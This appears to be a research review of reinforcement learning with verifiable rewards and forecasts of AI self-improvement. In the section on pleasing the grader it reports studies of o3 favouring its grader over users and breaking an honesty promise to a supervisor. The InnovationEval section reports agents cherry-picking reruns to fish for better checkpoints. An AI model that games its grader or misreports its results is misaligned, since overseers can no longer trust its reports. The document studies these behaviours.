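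Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several training pipelines. They predict that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This helps a developer who wants transfer if the favoured strategy is to check one's work. But varied training could also favour working out what the grader rewards, since that works in every environment that has a grader.

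### Learning to please the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that OpenAI's model o3 seems to have moved toward trying to please its grader during training. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's output, including a verifier. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that is trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what the developers want, so observation alone can't distinguish them.

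The team therefore set up a case in which the grader and the users preferred different things. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that rewarded double quotation marks in Python code and users who preferred single ones. Another copy was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. Python code runs the same with either style, and the documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy adopts the style that the grader in its documents rewards, the model is favouring the grader over the users.

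Højmark and colleagues first tried this on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, but preferences changed little in comparisons that didn't involve the grader.

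One test had higher stakes than quotation marks. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, and its written reasoning often made this explicit.

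This is transfer, though not the kind developers hope for. The models learned of these invented preferences only after the reinforcement learning, so the training can't have rewarded them for following those specific preferences. Instead, a general readiness to follow whatever preferences the grader seemed to have carried over. Learning to cheat on tests for reward strengthened this readiness in gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

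A tendency like this can look like broad improvement because it raises scores wherever a model can guess how the grading works, even if the work is no better. Measurements of transfer are therefore less trustworthy when another model does the grading, as in Anthropic's figures for open-ended sessions. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to have people grade uncheckable work, as Epoch did.

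It is unclear how general the effect is. The evidence comes from one run of one company's model, and the effect's strength varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. RLVR therefore doesn't always teach a model to follow its grader. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, to develop the tendency. Researchers could test whether the range of tasks matters by training copies of an open model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same amount of computing for each copy. This would also test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction.

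## What this implies for forecasts of self-improvement

Most forecasts of self-improving AI are about agents that write code, run experiments and help design the next model. This work yields far more than one bit of information per attempt. The limits on RLVR therefore apply only indirectly to these forecasts. They apply in full to the few forecasts about a model that learns only from pass/fail verdicts on its own attempts.

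### Two loops

In the narrow loop, a model attempts tasks, a fixed verifier marks each attempt pass or fail, and training updates that same model before the next round. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way. The tasks and verdicts are the only outside input, so N attempts can add at most N bits of information about what the verifier accepts.

In the research loop, AI agents do the work of an AI laboratory. An agent that tries a new training method sees error messages, loss curves (records of how a model's errors fall during training) and scores on many tests. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, one 300-token error message contains about 900 bits. The limit of one bit per episode doesn't cover this information, which the agent receives before any pass/fail verdict.

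A developer can also use the recipe the agents found to pretrain a new model from scratch on trillions of tokens, instead of training an existing model further. Specifying the best of 1,024 recipes takes only 10 bits, but the choice affects everything the new model learns.

Finding those 10 bits can still take many training runs. Suppose the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point, and a new recipe raises the average score by half a point. An agent would need about 63 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The logs of those runs might fill thousands of pages, nearly all of them irrelevant to which recipe is better.

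The two loops are connected because laboratories train the agents partly with RLVR. If pass/fail verdicts aren't enough for the agents to learn a skill needed for research, they have to get it from pretraining, from people or from a better training method.

### A bit budget for the narrow loop

Suppose a developer has a model generate $10^{13}$ tokens, about as many as Ord thinks GPT-4 trained on. That is nearly 400 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in training, if its attempts averaged 5,000 tokens. If each episode takes a million tokens, the model completes $10^7$ episodes, so the pass/fail verdicts can convey at most $10^7$ bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would supply about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, or 3.75 terabytes, using Ord's figure of 3 bits per token.

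The result depends heavily on the length of an episode:

| Tokens per episode | Most bits from $10^{13}$ tokens | Size | Number of 90,000-verdict runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 billion | 2.5 GB | 222,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 125 MB | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1.25 MB | 111 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 12.5 kB | 1 |

The last column uses Morris and colleagues' experiment for comparison, in which a 13-parameter model needed 90,000 verdicts for its gain on school maths. That gain was probably easy for a pretrained model, so harder skills may take many more verdicts. The table also assumes that every task has a pass rate near 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the million-token episodes would yield about 800,000 bits instead of 10 million.

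Whether 10 million bits are enough depends on what the model has to learn. They could specify many simple habits, but not a million separate facts of 20 bits each, which would take 20 million bits. A model could read the same facts in about 7 million tokens of text, fewer than it would generate in seven of the episodes of a million tokens each.

Transfer between tasks affects how much the model can learn as much as episode length does. If one of the 111 runs taught a habit that helps with every kind of work, that run might improve the model more than the other 110 combined.

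Episodes are also getting longer. The length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is an eightfold increase per year, faster than the seven-month doubling in METR's earlier work. If the tokens needed grow in proportion, a developer who trains on tasks at the limit of a model's ability must generate eight times as many tokens as the year before to collect the same number of pass/fail verdicts.

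### Tasks that can be repeated thousands of times

A large token budget doesn't help if the tasks can't be repeated. In June 2026, Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm* that a subject must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always behaves the same way and can be reset. Most coding tasks meet this condition. Buying something on Amazon's real website doesn't, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots practising there.

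AI research falls between these examples. An agent can restart a small training run from the same code and data any number of times, but each attempt takes time on expensive chips. Suppose a research exercise takes 12 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Collecting 90,000 pass/fail verdicts would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips could supply in four and a half days. If each attempt took 3,000 chip-hours, the same cluster would need just over three years.

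A large laboratory can therefore train agents on small experiments but not on many full-sized projects. It could never collect thousands of pass/fail results for decisions that can only be judged after a complete pretraining run. Skill at large projects would have to carry over from small ones or come from more detailed feedback than a final pass or fail.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most influential recent evidence about the research loop. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

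Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

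The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR also guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI's share is harder to establish than the acceleration itself, and METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

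The estimate compares two rates of measured progress, so it doesn't model how much a system can learn from a pass/fail result. Any shortage of information affected the scores in both periods. Progress on checkable tasks got faster, which is evidence against the idea that such a shortage has already begun to stall it. The estimate can't show whether the shortage will matter more as tasks get longer.

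It also can't show how much faster work without a verifier has become. As Lorica notes, much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that RLVR trains models for such tasks, so better scores don't necessarily mean that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a lack of judgement might not show up in benchmark scores until the easier work runs out.

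### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts sharply forward. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when two kinds of system will arrive. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

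In the update, all the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

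| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research work is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

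Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The last method uses the group's main model and keeps only the simulated futures that agree with METR's estimate. Requiring those futures to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moves the forecast later, because the higher starting point implies slower growth since then.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods draw on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If the true value of METR's figure were 1.3 instead of 2, several forecasts would all move later. Lifland and colleagues also warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. They published quickly and accept that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

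None of the methods includes a limit on feedback. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an earlier update from the same group, explains what the main model uses instead. The model originally used METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much computing would be needed to automate coding. The group now prefers to use $u - 1$, where $u$ is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They estimate how long $u - 1$ takes to double and extend the trend. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

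Past shortages of information have affected trends like these, but the trends don't show what those shortages were. Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the shortage won't get worse, or that developers will keep finding ways around it as fast as they have so far. This assumption is safest for coding, where tests are easy to run, and least safe for research taste. It may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, and a laboratory can't repeat that process thousands of times.

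Other forecasters put less weight on the recent acceleration. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both estimates are for an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### What researchers expect to get in the way

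In September 2026, Patel asked three AI researchers what technical problem would be to blame if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). The researchers were John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten.

Millidge's answer was a lasting gap between training environments and the real world. Models might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark but still fail to generalise beyond it. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some of this generalisation in practice.

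Schulman expects the weakest skills to limit the pace of progress. A new model impresses people for about a month, and then they run into its poor judgement or its inability to check its own work. So an AI that writes code far faster than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive. If coding takes 70% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the other 30% still takes as long as before, and the whole job gets only about 3.3 times faster.

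O'Neill questions whether today's training recipe, which combines transformers with reinforcement learning, can sustain AI progress. Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depended on many separate inventions. AI progress might similarly require a new recipe. If AI systems built with the current recipe can't invent its replacement, progress could stall even with millions of automated researchers.

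A Chinese news account by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", or recursive self-improvement), covers more of the debate. O'Neill distinguished research that improves a known measure from open-ended science, in which nobody can state the goal beforehand. His example was the shift from DeepMind's attempt to solve intelligence through games to Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to predict the next token of large amounts of text. Improving the scores DeepMind was trying to raise would not have led to that decision.

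Schulman argued that laboratories need large post-training teams because people have to judge how a model should behave in a great many situations. Millidge added that a self-driving loop must keep proposing goals, pursuing them and judging the results for a long time without going off course. A fixed verifier only judges results, and only for goals that someone has already chosen.

The three also discussed whether a model could keep learning while people use it. O'Neill described how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if its scores have improved. Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation make a model forget older skills after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those skills better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that further training of the same base model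 eventually stops helping, which is why developers keep pretraining new ones. This is a practical reason to expect fast self-improvement to depend on the research loop rather than the narrow one.

O'Neill also suggested why progress from reinforcement learning looks smooth. A model's pass rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%. If a developer trains the model on 50 tasks and the jumps happen at different times, each one raises the average pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points. A forecaster who extrapolates the average therefore assumes a steady supply of tasks that the model is about to learn, which depends on people or models writing new tasks of suitable difficulty.

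Despite these doubts, all three researchers found it plausible that AI will make AI researchers ten times more productive within two years, and Schulman thought AI might surpass top experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three or four years.

### Why Patel now expects a fast research loop

Patel argued in 2025 that pass/fail verdicts convey very little information, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He gives his reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). AI has advanced fastest on well-scoped mathematical problems, and Patel thinks skill at well-scoped problems matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. AI laboratories mainly want recipes that work, so persistent trial and error would be very valuable to them, whereas mathematicians mainly want new concepts and understanding, which a list of proved conjectures can't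 replace.

He adds that the companies already report heavy use of AI in their own research. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 within one summer. OpenAI's figure measures use rather than results, and Anthropic's depends on what the company counts as leading.

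One objection is that someone has to define a measure before agents can improve on it. Cindy Wu argued that turning vague aims into measures that models can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has good measures. One is loss on held-out text, or how badly a model predicts text it didn't train on. Others, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, don't depend on any particular method.

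Patel also cites a study he funded on pretraining from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better methods of making synthetic text. Human machine-learning researchers can improve both without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so Patel expects AI systems doing research to manage it too.

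That finding also weakens the case for held-out loss as a measure. The score depends on which text the researchers hold out, and a model trained on carefully filtered text may be worse at predicting ordinary web pages but more useful. If most progress comes from choosing better data, someone still has to decide what counts as better. Tests such as unfamiliar video games can help, but each covers only part of what people want from a model.

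His change of mind is at least consistent, because the one-bit limit applies to pass/fail verdicts in the narrow loop, while his forecast depends on agents running experiments and reading the results. His forecast still requires RLVR, or whatever replaces it, to make those agents good enough at research.

### RSI Bench

Two recent tests measure how good they are. The first is RSI Bench, from the data company Scale AI. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data, designing architectures and making models run faster. About 60 AI researchers contributed to the tasks.

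Each task gives an agent a working system to improve and up to 12 hours of H100 time. The agent can run experiments and check its progress as often as it likes. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap it closed between the original system and the best score theoretically possible:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible} - \text{baseline}}$$

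If the original system solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points, for a score of 71. The score is negative if the agent's version does worse than the original. Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. The models made progress on infrastructure and post-training, but none averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. They often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't happened yet.

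The best theoretical score may be out of anyone's reach, so a score of 29.7% doesn't mean that AI is 30% of the way to automating research. This problem is probably worst in pretraining. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0, and text is so unpredictable that no model could get below 2.5. The benchmark would treat zero as the best possible loss, so a perfect researcher would score only 17%. An agent that scored 6.2% would have made over a third of the possible improvement. Scores from human researchers with the same chips and time limit would make the results much easier to interpret.

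How much scores improve between models is as relevant to forecasts as the scores themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, and its successor, released about a month later, scored 4.8 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a trend. But RSI Bench tasks are also good training material, because they are scored automatically, can restart from the same point and take at most 12 chip-hours per attempt. A laboratory could create thousands of similar tasks, and their graded scores can provide more information than pass/fail results. Weak results on short, well-measured research tasks in December 2026 are therefore little guide to how agents will do on them a year later.

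### InnovationEval

In the second test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents carry out a complete research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) told agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a human-written paper that the agents hadn't seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The score is the agent's improvement over the existing method, as a share of SDPO's improvement.

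| Agent | Had it seen the SDPO paper? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on generous assumptions |
| Claude Fable 5 | no | no real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes, probably in training | highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes, probably in training | tried SDPO and gave up after several poor results |

Sol's 35% drops to 15% when Epoch compares methods after similar amounts of time, because Sol's method made training much slower. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could see. The results for agents that knew about SDPO suggest that agents are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as by a shortage of original ones.

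Sol and Fable 5 also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, so an agent can report progress when it has made none. Unless people check every result, which would make them the bottleneck in the research loop, later experiments will build on noise.

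InnovationEval tested only one project, so an unusual choice of target could explain part of the result. The target, SDPO, is still relevant because it provides feedback throughout an attempt instead of only at the end. Agents that could invent such methods could ease the narrow loop's shortage of information. The agents Epoch tested could not yet do this, although Owen and Bye note that they score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

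### Judgement in research

Tests of research judgement have given even weaker results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its capability evaluations, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though they kept improving quickly at tasks with automatic checks.

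Salvaggio describes a similar experiment with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Agents received each paper's research question but not the paper, and human researchers graded their work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when an approach had failed and they should start again.

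These results fit Ord's prediction that abilities with a verifier will improve more than those without one. They don't show that RLVR failed to teach judgement, because there are no scores from before the training. They also show that a forecast based on benchmark scores could predict those scores correctly and still be wrong about when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

### Which forecasts depend on the disputed views

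The starvation view and the reweighting view would each rule out some forecasts and leave others almost untouched:

| Forecast | If verdicts convey too little | If RLVR only reweights |
|---|---|---|
| One model and a fixed set of verifiers reach expert level in most fields | Falls | Falls |
| Models keep improving at short tasks with cheap checks | Stands | Stands until they reach the base model's limits |
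| AI makes AI research about twice as fast | Stands | Stands |
| A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 | Needs another source of research judgement | Needs better base models or a lot of search |
| AI beats experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Needs a new way of learning first | Needs much better base models first |

The closed narrow loop fails under both views. If verdicts convey too little information, the model runs out of computing power long before it has learned the facts and skills of most professions. If RLVR only reweights, the model stops improving once it reliably does everything its base model could occasionally do, no matter how many more verdicts it receives.

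A twofold speed-up in research is consistent with either view of RLVR because it doesn't require models to learn anything new from pass/fail feedback. Agents that reliably write code, fix bugs and run experiments can save researchers a great deal of time with skills the base model already had. METR's estimate may still be wrong for other reasons.

The 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is more open to doubt. On the starvation view, agents will get too few verdicts on whole research projects to learn good judgement from them, so they would have to learn it from text, experts' comments or practice on small experiments. Lifland and colleagues' straight-line forecast for research taste would be too early unless agents could learn fast enough from one of these sources.

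On the reweighting view, search could partly make up for the lack of new abilities. Suppose an agent proposes a valuable idea once in 1,000 attempts. If testing each idea takes 12 chip-hours, finding the valuable one takes about 12,000 chip-hours, which is easily within a large laboratory's means. If each test takes 3,000 chip-hours, finding it takes about 3 million. But if the base model would practically never write the idea, no feasible search will find it. O'Neill fears this is the case for a replacement for today's training recipe. New base models could expand what search can find if agents or people can improve pretraining, where RSI Bench scores are lowest.

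The forecast that AI will beat experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 is the most vulnerable to the limits of pass/fail feedback, because many of those tasks have no verifier and can't be repeated thousands of times. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to speed up AI progress as a whole, rather than RLVR to teach each of these tasks separately. Patel likewise thinks that narrow skill at AI research will lead to more general systems. For either forecast to hold, agents trained mainly on tasks where feedback is easy to get must discover how to train models on tasks where it is scarce.
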